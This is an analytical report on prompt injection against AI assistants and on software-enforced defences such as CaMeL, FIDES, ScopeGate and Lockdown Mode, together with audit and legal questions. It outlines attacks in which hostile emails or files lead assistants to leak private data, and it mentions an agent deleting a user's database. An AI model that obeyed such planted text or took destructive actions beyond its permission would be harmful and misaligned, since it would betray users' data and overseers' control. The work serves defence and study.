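Most published prompt injection incidents are also tests of a kind, run by researchers who often work for companies that sell defences, so they are not clearly a better guide to the danger than laboratory tests.

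Their commercial interest does not make the findings false, and vendors confirmed and fixed most of them. One working demonstration disproves a claim that data never leaves, but the published demonstrations can't be used to estimate how often it does, because researchers seldom publish the attacks that failed. OpenAI's bug bounty pays outsiders for prompt injection findings that show "a realistic attack path" to users' data, so researchers have to prove that such a path exists but have little reason to measure how reliably it works.

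Vendors' statements about real attacks have the opposite weakness. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", but outsiders cannot check the records behind this statement, or those behind Microsoft's statements about Copilot. The company itself may miss a successful theft because it can look like ordinary use. OpenAI's statement is also more than a year old. In the same post, the company predicted that attackers would spend significant time and resources on prompt injection.

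Criminals have targeted people who use assistants, but the publishers of postmark-mcp and the malicious ClawHub skills mostly relied on people to install harmful software. That method is older and simpler than misleading a model. If it keeps working with little effort, a low number of known prompt injection thefts may reflect what criminals prefer as much as how well the defences work. That number could rise quickly if assistants gain access to more valuable accounts.

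### What a lower rate is worth

OpenAI calls resistance to prompt injection "a hard, open problem" and compares the attacks to web scams, which people still fall for after decades of warnings. Its goal is an assistant as reliable as "your most trustworthy and security-savvy colleague or friend", though even such a person occasionally makes a security mistake. Google also presents the problem as needing continued work, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fix it completely.

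A lower rate is still valuable. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, even when attempts are not independent. If 10,000 hostile emails reached assistants, about 60 would succeed on average at Fable 5's single-attempt rate of 0.6%, and about ten at Fable 5.1's 0.1%. If real attacks roughly resemble Gray Swan's and attackers don't respond by sending six times as many, a company that switches models can expect fewer thefts, and can reasonably count that as a benefit when deciding whether to use an assistant at all.

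A vendor cannot use a failure rate of 0.1% to promise that an assistant "only" summarises documents or "only" acts on request, because testers found exceptions and a single exception makes such a promise false. Even a rate of zero would show only that none of the attacks they tried had worked. The vendor can honestly report how often the assistant failed, against which attacks and after how many attempts.

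## Which limits can software enforce whatever the model does?

A vendor can make firmer promises about the software around a model than about the model itself, because limits enforced by that software, such as Zapier's confirmation page, do not depend on what the model writes. These limits can also fail, as the code sandboxes of ChatGPT and Copilot did. But they fail because engineers left a gap, which the engineers can close once somebody finds it.

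The vendor can build such a limit in three main ways: by removing a capability, checking each action before it happens, or tracking where each piece of data came from. All three make the assistant less useful.

### Taking capabilities away

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple way to decide what to remove. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

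- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader, because it covers deleting a file as well as sending one. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work unsupervised.

Meta's main example is an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could get it to forward private messages to an attacker. The developer could prevent this by letting the bot read only mail from trusted senders, though attackers sometimes take over trusted accounts. Running the bot in a test environment without real data would also work, but then it couldn't handle the user's actual email. The most practical choice is probably to let the bot send mail only to trusted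 recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. It might research a subject on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems.

Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent needed no untrustworthy input to delete Lemkin's database.

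OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a commercial example of removing capabilities. OpenAI announced this optional setting for large organisations on 13 February in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. When it is on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends "no live network requests" outside OpenAI's own network. An attacker therefore cannot collect data from the addresses ChatGPT opens. The setting also disables agent mode and deep research, a feature for long research tasks, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web or downloading files to analyse.

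These restrictions would have closed several channels that researchers used against ChatGPT, including the 2023 image leak. With them on, search results may be old or missing, and the user cannot use the agent at all. OpenAI says most people do not need the setting.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting does not restrict. Memory, file uploads and shared conversations still work, and the programming agent Codex keeps its network access. On personal accounts, the setting blocks both live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In a company-managed workspace, it does not automatically disable every app, so the administrator has to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI recommends against allowing any action in an untrusted app. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, but warns that the app can still supply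 the data an attacker wants.

In February, OpenAI wrote that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain features. The help page adds that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", because of the apps that remain, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. OpenAI can be sure that a feature is off without being sure that it has found every other way data could leave. It launched Lockdown Mode a week before it finished fixing the website-name channel in ChatGPT's code sandbox, and it is unclear whether the setting would have blocked that channel.

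### Checking each action

Some jobs can't be done without a dangerous tool. For example, a customer-service agent that handles refunds must be able to send money, so its operator has to control which refunds it sends.

In June 2026 the independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic reported in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common software for building agents leaves this control to the developer. He examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All of them let a developer limit which tools the model can call, but none checked by default whether the values in a particular call were authorised. If the model asked to pay a correctly formatted account number that belonged to an attacker, the software would pass the request on.

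Mellafe Zuvic did not test any live service, and Stripe's own servers may run checks he could not see. Developers can also add an approval step themselves, and his finding covers cases where they don't.

Ordinary login permissions do not limit an agent to the actions it is meant to take. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an OAuth permission covers a type of operation, such as making payments, but does not restrict it to the payee and amount the user had in mind.

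Mellafe Zuvic built a control called ScopeGate to fill the gap. For each call, it checks that:

1. the operator has listed the tool;
2. restricted values, such as account numbers, are on an approved list;
3. any payment is within a set limit;
4. the call carries a key that prevents accidental repeats, if the operator requires one.

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. The model takes no part in the decision and cannot change the lists.

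In a simulated shop, LangChain's default software carried out an unauthorised payout that ScopeGate refused. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around its checks. One of these had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a valid number. A language model then spent 40 rounds adapting its requests to ScopeGate's refusals, and all 29 of its unauthorised calls failed. In a separate payment test, ScopeGate refused all ten attempts by another model to make an unauthorised payout.

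Comparing an account number with a list gives the same answer every time, so the small samples are not a serious problem for the basic result. The main danger is another bug like the one with invalid numbers, which only more varied testing would find. The samples are weaker evidence of usefulness. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, but a control that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still pass that test about 6% of the time.

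A control like ScopeGate's lists is most valuable for low-cost models. In a related test of 27 models, the low-cost ones attempted unauthorised calls 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for leading ones. The lists would apply equally to both groups.

### Permissions for a single task

A fixed list of permissions suits a general assistant less well than a refund desk, where the work is much the same every day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should cover which tools an agent sees, whether the current step needs them, what values it may use, how much data comes back, and what authority it passes to other agents. For a general assistant, someone would have to work out these limits again for each task.

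*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this using the OAuth permissions that services already define. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that would cover it. It prompts the user to grant any that are missing and blocks every call outside the granted set. In tests with invented requests to ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, this added 1–6% to the running time.

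The burden on users was greater. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, they had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on their habits. MiniScope also has the weakness that *Beyond OAuth* describes. Once a user has granted permission to send email, it does not stop a misled model from choosing the wrong recipient.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, address this with a system called IntentCap, which controls which sources may supply each value. In their example, a user asks an agent to copy tables from two PDFs into spreadsheets and then post one issue in a named GitHub project. The PDFs should determine the contents of the spreadsheets, and perhaps the text of the issue, but not which project it is posted in.

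For each action, a language model drafts a permission called a lease. Before the agent posts an issue, ordinary software checks that the project name in the lease came from the user's request. The lease expires once the issue is posted. The software blocks the action if the name came from hidden text in a PDF, or if the agent mistook a table heading for a project name.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When they changed it to treat every source as equally trustworthy, it wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, which suggests that keeping the sources separate accounts for most of its protection. They have not yet measured how much delay it adds or how it performs in live attacks or against attackers who adapt. The agent could still copy something private from a PDF into the text of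 a public issue.

A third design withholds permissions before the agent starts. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task would need. The agent does not receive the others, so it cannot use them. SkillScope's written conditions, by contrast, sometimes failed because the agent overlooked them.

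Noyan tested the design on 100 tasks from a fictional company and gave riskier permissions more weight. Compared with an agent that always held all 15 permissions, limits based on the employee's department reduced exposure by 27.9%. Adding the task model raised the reduction to 84.4%. However, about a fifth of the tasks lost a permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes the reduction in exposure from those mistakes.

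Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system must deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that on average at least 90% of the permissions it grants must be necessary. No version met both conditions. An attacker who could alter the task description might also cause the model to grant unnecessary permissions.

Noyan also tried fixed rules against risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. With the task model switched off, these rules blocked 31% of legitimate tasks in the data department and 22% in the security department. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair, but were blocked because the department held both. He suggests applying such rules when the agent tries to use the second permission. Meta's rule would likewise block much more work if a company applied it to a whole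 department instead of a session.

### Tracking where data came from

An approved list is little help when the right value is in a document. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the file he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the file's name. The assistant has to get the address from the notes, which somebody may have tampered with.

In 2023, Willison proposed a partial solution to prompt injection that uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out in this design. If the assistant has to find an email address in meeting notes, hostile text in the notes cannot directly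 change what the privileged model plans, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address.

The researchers' own system, CaMeL, adds a record of where each value came from. It would handle the request about Bob in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to find the notes, extract the address and file name, fetch the file and send it.
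2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything derived from that value inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If Bob's address came from an untrusted source, it can refuse to send the file or ask the user first.

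Hostile text cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finishes writing it before anything reads the notes. Like a parameterised query, CaMeL works even if the model can't reliably separate instructions from data. David C doubts anyone will build a model that can.

Microsoft's FIDES is similar but plans one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the contents under a name and shows the planning model only that name. The model can pass the contents to another tool without reading them. If it does read them, FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks actions with serious consequences.

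Some tasks depend on the content of the hidden data. For example, a user might ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planning model can query a quarantined model about whether there is a request, and FIDES restricts the answer to true or false. A hostile email might cause the quarantined model to return "true" wrongly, but that answer can't carry new instructions. A second query then extracts the date and names, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

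### What the tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With FIDES's policies on, no attack succeeded, excluding three cases that the team judged harmless or wrongly scored. An ordinary assistant without policies let 152 attacks through. The table shows how many tasks each version completed using OpenAI's GPT-4o when there were no attacks.

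| Version | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary assistant with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies hurt the ordinary assistant most in banking and Slack, because it soon read something untrusted and could then do little else. FIDES recovered some of the loss by keeping untrusted text hidden. It did worse on travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the stored data. Its travel score rose from 41% to 68% with o1, a stronger model. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

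Better models cannot recover all of the loss, because several banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy is meant to prevent.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) later tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models and found a similar tradeoff. CaMeL's policies blocked every attack in the completed runs but roughly halved the number of tasks it finished, to 18 of 48 with each model. The paper also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal information by skipping a step, which CaMeL did not always account for, and CaMeL never tracked the software that restarts a failed program.

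Garby and colleagues built a system that finished about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. It lets the planning model mark some untrusted data as acceptable before reading it. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent followed the user's instruction, so the tracking had no violation to detect.

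Small models have more trouble with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 models that anyone can download, most small enough to run on a personal computer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. But with CaMeL the models completed 24.9% of the tasks, compared with 59.4% without protection, and processed more than three times as much text. The smaller models often wrote programs that would not run. This was a hard test, because CaMeL's designers had mainly used large commercial models, but it matters to anyone who wants an assistant that keeps data on their own machine.

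CaMeL also needs more preparation from developers. The privileged model writes its program before it receives any tool results, so it needs a description of their format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to document what every tool returns before CaMeL was reasonably useful. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with alternatives for what might appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, versus about five on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models.

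Hostile text on the screen could not add steps to such a plan, but a deceptive page could still lead the agent to choose the wrong alternative. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because those policies require actions with a clear meaning. A policy can restrict "send email", but a click might log the user in, delete a file or open a website.

### One request, three approaches

Costa and colleagues illustrate how the approaches differ with an example. A user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails contains hidden instructions to send an outsider another message from the mailbox.

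| Approach | The message to the outsider | The summary for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Removing capabilities (Lockdown Mode on a personal account) | Blocked if the assistant cannot send email | The user probably has to supply the emails and send the summary by hand |
| Checking each action (a list of approved recipients) | Refused, because the outsider is not on the list | Sent if the manager is on the list |
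| Tracking data (CaMeL or FIDES) | Not in the plan, because the planning model never reads the email | Sent if the policy allows the manager to see it |

Each approach can stop the theft, but none makes the summary reliable. Under FIDES, the quarantined model still reads the hostile email, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the email could make it produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require everything in the outgoing message to come from trusted sources, but the assistant then couldn't send summaries of untrusted emails, including useful ones.

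The message to the manager is also an outbound channel. If the summary includes a line from an unrelated email about a colleague's salary, a list of approved recipients will not stop it. FIDES can, because it records who may read each email. But it would also block the whole summary if the manager had not received the original emails, even though the user asked to send it. A company could instead choose a policy that treats a disclosure as intentional when it follows from the user's request, which is more convenient but less protective.

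The choice of policy also matters when an attacker plants false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with normal policies and never with strict ones. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write in real products.

Even a good policy may not cover rules that apply to a whole task. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it has no natural way to require an agent to resolve or pass on every security incident before finishing. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds software that checks the entire plan against such rules before it runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the model receives an explanation of how and can try again.

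### Who writes the policy?

The request about Project X refers to "my manager" without giving an address. The software could look the manager up in a company directory if somebody has decided to trust that directory. Otherwise it has to ask the user.

Letting the model write the rules would save people this work, but the limits would then depend on the model again. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, in which the agent's own model writes a policy for each request and ordinary software enforces it. The software enforced the policies as written, but they let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, 676 times in total. The policies also blocked actions that users needed, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.4% to 43.8%.

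CapLite uses fixed rules based on the tools' names and descriptions. It allows an action only if the recipient, amount or other important value appears in the user's request, or the user confirms it. If a user asked it to email their manager without giving the address, it would have to ask for the address. In its developers' tests, all 13,935 attacks failed and CapLite processed less text than an unprotected agent, but it completed only 28.1% of tasks.

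People find policies difficult too. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he still hadn't fully figured out the permission system in Amazon's cloud service. If the software asks the user whenever its policy doesn't settle a question, it again depends on approval prompts, which people often approve out of habit.

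A large company can hire specialists to write policies for its staff. Most other customers will rely on the vendor's choices, usually without seeing the rules or the software that enforces them.

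## What would a scope guarantee that outsiders can check contain?

When a vendor writes the rules for an assistant and also runs the software that enforces them, its customers mostly have to trust it on both. Whether outsiders can check depends on how the vendor words its claim and what records it shares. Security engineers have had standards for this kind of enforcement software since the 1970s, and recent guidance on agents repeats much of their content.

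### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that defences against outsiders were mostly adequate, but that most systems had no adequate defence against a malicious user who already had an account. Such a user could take control by finding a mistake in the operating system. A typical operating system had more than 100,000 instructions, which was too many for anyone to rule out mistakes.

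Anderson proposed a much smaller component, the reference monitor, to stand between programs and everything they might use. Whenever a program tried to use a file, another program or a device, the monitor would check whether the user had permission, and whether the permission was for reading or writing. He set three conditions for the hardware and software that did this:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
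2. It runs every time.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be sure it is correct.

Some controls on assistants have failed these conditions. OpenAI's check on image addresses did not run in its iPhone app. A browser extension could answer Claude Dispatch's approval prompts in place of the user. A language model that reviews another model's actions fails the third condition, because nobody can analyse billions of parameters well enough to show that it will always decide correctly. It may still be a useful filter, but it can't support a guarantee. ScopeGate's lists of approved values come closer to supporting one, though its bug with invalid numbers shows that small programs need testing too.

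Anderson also wrote that a reference monitor only confines programs. Somebody first has to define what "secure" means for a particular use, group of users and threat. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states, "A trusted system must be trusted for something." For example, a sandbox that blocks every internet connection does not help a customer who is worried about deleted files.

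Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a broader set of design principles in 1975. Azizi Search's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a summary of their paper, describes complete mediation as the rule that a system must check every access to every object. Their list also includes least privilege and fail-safe defaults. Under fail-safe defaults, a system allows only what somebody has permitted, so a newly added tool can do nothing until somebody grants it access.

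The principle of open design matters to outsiders because it says that protection should not depend on secrecy. A list of approved payees works just as well after an attacker has read it, but a filter for suspicious wording may not, because an attacker who studies it can word text to get past it. Vendors therefore have a better excuse for keeping their classifiers secret than for hiding their fixed rules.

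### What current guidance asks for

OWASP applies complete mediation to assistants by telling developers to check authorisation in the system that receives a tool's request, rather than let the model decide what it may do. It also recommends keeping logs and limiting how often a tool can run, but says these measures only reduce the damage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 list advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a companion principle, "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires.

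In May 2026, government agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It describes an imaginary company that checked its purchasing agent's permissions only when installing it. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. The agencies recommend checking authorisation for each request and having designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

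NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* focuses on identity and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions. It warns that people often give an agent their own password, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. It also warns that an agent under strict limits may still find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. A vendor's list of permissions can therefore be accurate and still understate what the agent could reach on a badly maintained network.

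This guidance is not yet a standard that a buyer could require a product to meet. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In September OWASP announced that it had been given an Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to enforcement while an agent is running. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the relevant standards immature.

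### Questions to ask about a claim

For now, a buyer has to examine each claim separately. These seven questions turn the published requirements into something a buyer can ask a vendor:

1. **Does the claim describe an effect or only a feature?** "Web search" is a feature, while "company data can reach an outside website" is an effect. OWASP warns that a tool meant for writing files can do almost anything if it works by running operating-system commands, so the name of a feature may reveal little about its effects.
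2. **Does the limit apply to every tool that can have this effect?** Complete mediation requires this. OWASP gives the example of a plugin that a developer tried and then replaced, but left available to the assistant.
3. **Does it hold when the assistant combines tools?** Natanzi and Tang point out that safe components can interact unsafely when a model chains them together.
4. **What enforces it?** Natanzi and Tang prefer controls outside the model wherever a developer can express the rule that way, partly because people can audit them.
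5. **What happens after an update?** The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approving particular versions of tools and verifying them regularly.
6. **What evidence can an outsider see?** Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, describes two industry coalitions' request for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did.
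7. **What risk does the vendor admit?** Natanzi and Tang suggest publishing "security cards" that list a system's tool privileges, known limitations and intended uses. OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode already does part of this.

### Three claims under the questions

OpenAI said its 2023 browser made only GET requests, Microsoft made a claim about view permissions in Copilot, and Atlassian's Rovo has a web-search switch. Each of these answers some of these questions.

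| Question | GET-only browser | Copilot's view permissions | Rovo's web-search switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect or feature? | A type of web request | An effect: whose data Copilot can show a user | A feature |
| Every tool with that effect? | No, only OpenAI's own browser | Company data, with limits for some outside sources | No, another tool could open web addresses |
| Combinations of tools? | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
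| What enforces it? | Probably the browser's software | The access controls used across Microsoft 365 | A product setting |
| How could an outsider test it? | Run a website and read its logs | Ask about a file the user cannot open | Turn search off and ask Rovo to open a test page |

OpenAI's claim was easy to test but limited the wrong thing for a customer worried about privacy. Even as a limit on actions it needed care, because some forms, such as search boxes, use GET requests, and some sites change a setting when a visitor opens a link. OpenAI could have written:

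> ChatGPT's browser sends only GET requests, so it cannot complete most orders or account changes. But it can send any text from your conversation to a website by including it in the web address. Plugins may be able to do more.

This is a disclosure, not a guarantee of privacy. To promise that data would not leave, OpenAI would have needed to add a control such as the address check it described in 2026, and apply it to plugins and images as well.

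Microsoft's claim about Copilot comes closer to a guarantee that outsiders can check. Microsoft says Copilot relies on the same underlying access controls as the company's other workplace services, so the limit does not depend on the model's judgement. A customer can test this by creating a file that only one of two employees can open, then asking Copilot about it from both accounts.

But Microsoft's wording varies. Its main privacy page said that Copilot "only surfaces" data the user may view, while a Microsoft training page says it "only accesses" such data. The first version limits what appears in an answer, and the second also limits what the software reads on the way to one. Another training page says the permissions model "can help ensure" that data won't "unintentionally leak", which no test could disprove. None of these sentences tells a customer where data can go once Copilot has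 read it. A checkable version might say:

> Copilot reads only what the signed-in employee has permission to open. It can send data outside the company through Bing web queries and through agents and plugins that an administrator has allowed. Software outside the model blocks every other route, including images, saved files and code. Administrators can see every outgoing request.

The EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak attacks would each have disproved the third sentence, so Microsoft could not truthfully have published it before the last ReLeak fix. Publishing it after that fix would still commit Microsoft to a specific promise, which a researcher could show was broken by finding another route.

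The wording of Rovo's switch needs the least change. Atlassian could have added, "Rovo can still open web addresses when search is off." A stronger setting would let Rovo contact only sites on an approved list, whichever tool it used. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, because the list would also restrict tools added later. Approved sites that forward requests elsewhere would still be a risk.

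All three rewritten claims would also need a date, the product version they apply to and a promise to tell customers before a new tool changes whether the claim is true. Without these, a customer who tested the product in March would not know whether the result still applied in June.

### Who could do the checking?

Customers can best check what an assistant does with their own data, provided they have useful logs. Natanzi and Tang recommend recording which documents the assistant retrieved, the values in each tool call, the enforcement software's decisions, the user's approvals and the model version. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that administrators can search Copilot's history, which includes prompts, responses and citations. Such a search could reveal a strange answer, but it would help less with EchoLeak, where the hostile email could prevent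 Copilot from citing it, or with a request that Microsoft's own servers sent after the conversation had ended.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no permission to write to their own logs, so a misled agent cannot alter the evidence. It also warns that tools may act outside the part of the system an organisation monitors, and that long, repetitive logs can hide what matters. Detailed logs also create a privacy problem, since they may contain the emails and files the company wants to protect.

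To examine whether any tool bypasses a scope limit, auditors need access that a vendor won't give every customer, including the code that enforces the limit, its settings and a record of changes. Many cloud companies already pay an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report, which examines the security controls that the company describes. For the more demanding type of report, the firm also tests whether those controls worked over a period of months. A vendor could include a scope claim among its controls, but customers would have to read the description closely, because an auditor who tests "web search is off" may never test whether another tool opens web pages.

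Independent testers need less, and for many of the attacks in the public record, an ordinary account, a stable version to test and permission to publish would be enough. They also need legal protection, because a vendor's terms may forbid attacks even on the tester's own account. The Australian Signals Directorate says that weaknesses in current evaluations can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Those weaknesses matter less for a narrow limit that software enforces, because a single forbidden connection is enough to disprove the claim that the limit holds.

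Regulators can demand records that other outsiders cannot see, including the server logs behind Microsoft's statements about real attacks and the method used to search those logs. Regulators would need staff who could interpret the logs.

### What happened with app privacy labels

Security cards would resemble the privacy labels in phone app stores, which show how unreliable such declarations can be when nobody checks them. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in these labels themselves, declaring what data their apps collect.

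In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues opened 1,687 iPhone apps, recorded the data each one sent and compared it with the app's privacy label. At least 276 apps, about one in six, sent data that their developers had not declared. The researchers did not use the apps after opening them, so the true number was probably higher. They concluded that Apple had not validated the labels when it approved the apps.

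In 2023, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the labels in Google's version for 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies. It found false or misleading labels for nearly 80% of the apps. This is weaker evidence about what the apps did, because Mozilla only compared two documents, but in many cases the developer had evidently got at least one of them wrong.

A standard card for AI assistants would probably have similar errors if vendors filled it in and nobody tested the answers. Assistants may be harder to label than phone apps, because their behaviour depends on which tools a user connects. But the app labels did make errors easier to find. If a developer declares that an app collects no data, a researcher can check that claim against the app's network traffic. It is harder to check a long and vague privacy policy this way.

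### What the law adds

A false product statement can have legal consequences, but the best-known rules and cases were not written with tool calls in mind.

The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions given in its instructions, technical documents, and promotional or sales materials. An advertising claim such as "Only summarises your documents" could therefore help establish what the vendor has to assess. The definition applies to systems with or without tools.

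It matters most for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, where providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and build systems that record events automatically. A general office assistant is not high-risk just because it can send email. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but during 2026 the European Parliament and EU governments both backed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

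Rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, and can request access to a model to evaluate it. But many scope failures come from the software around the model, such as a list of image sites or a network block, so evaluating the model alone could miss them.

US federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions. A literally true statement can be deceptive if it leaves a false impression. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, so a vendor that promised "no outbound traffic" would need evidence first.

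In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text. That case was about accuracy, but the same principle could apply to a claim about what an assistant can read or send.

The Air Canada ruling of February 2024 also concerned what a chatbot said. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow such refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

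The tribunal did not accept that Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another. By similar reasoning, a warning on a separate help page might not excuse a misleading advertisement for an assistant. But the decision does not bind other courts, and it involved a chatbot's statement about its company's policy rather than a company's claim about its assistant's scope.

The state lawsuits of October 2026 are closer in that respect, because they challenge how a vendor described its product. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The alleged harms, including encouragement of delusions and dangerous medical advice, came from conversations rather than from tools that sent data or changed files. OpenAI says it has built protections for different ages. If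 the states win, vendors may become more careful with the word "safe", but the cases would not settle what "read-only" or "asks first" means.

### Would strict guarantees rule out useful agents?

People buy agents to handle work that they have not planned in detail. Tight limits get in the way of that work, as CaMeL's results on banking tasks showed, and nobody can list in advance every permission for a job that changes along the way. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* notes that an agent's behaviour may evolve as it gathers information, which complicates least privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

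Anderson faced a similar objection in 1972. He accepted that adding strict software controls to existing machines would make them much less efficient, and he doubted that rebuilding existing operating systems would be practical or affordable. He proposed designing new systems around a small, fast check. Designs such as FIDES take a similar approach with assistants, but the resulting assistants still complete fewer tasks.

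A vendor could, however, guarantee only some of an agent's actions. For example, it could promise that the agent will never pay anyone outside an approved list, because payments are hard to reverse, but leave the agent free to choose hotels, compare prices and draft messages. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting with restricted access and extending it gradually, so a company could relax a strict initial limit if the agent proved reliable.

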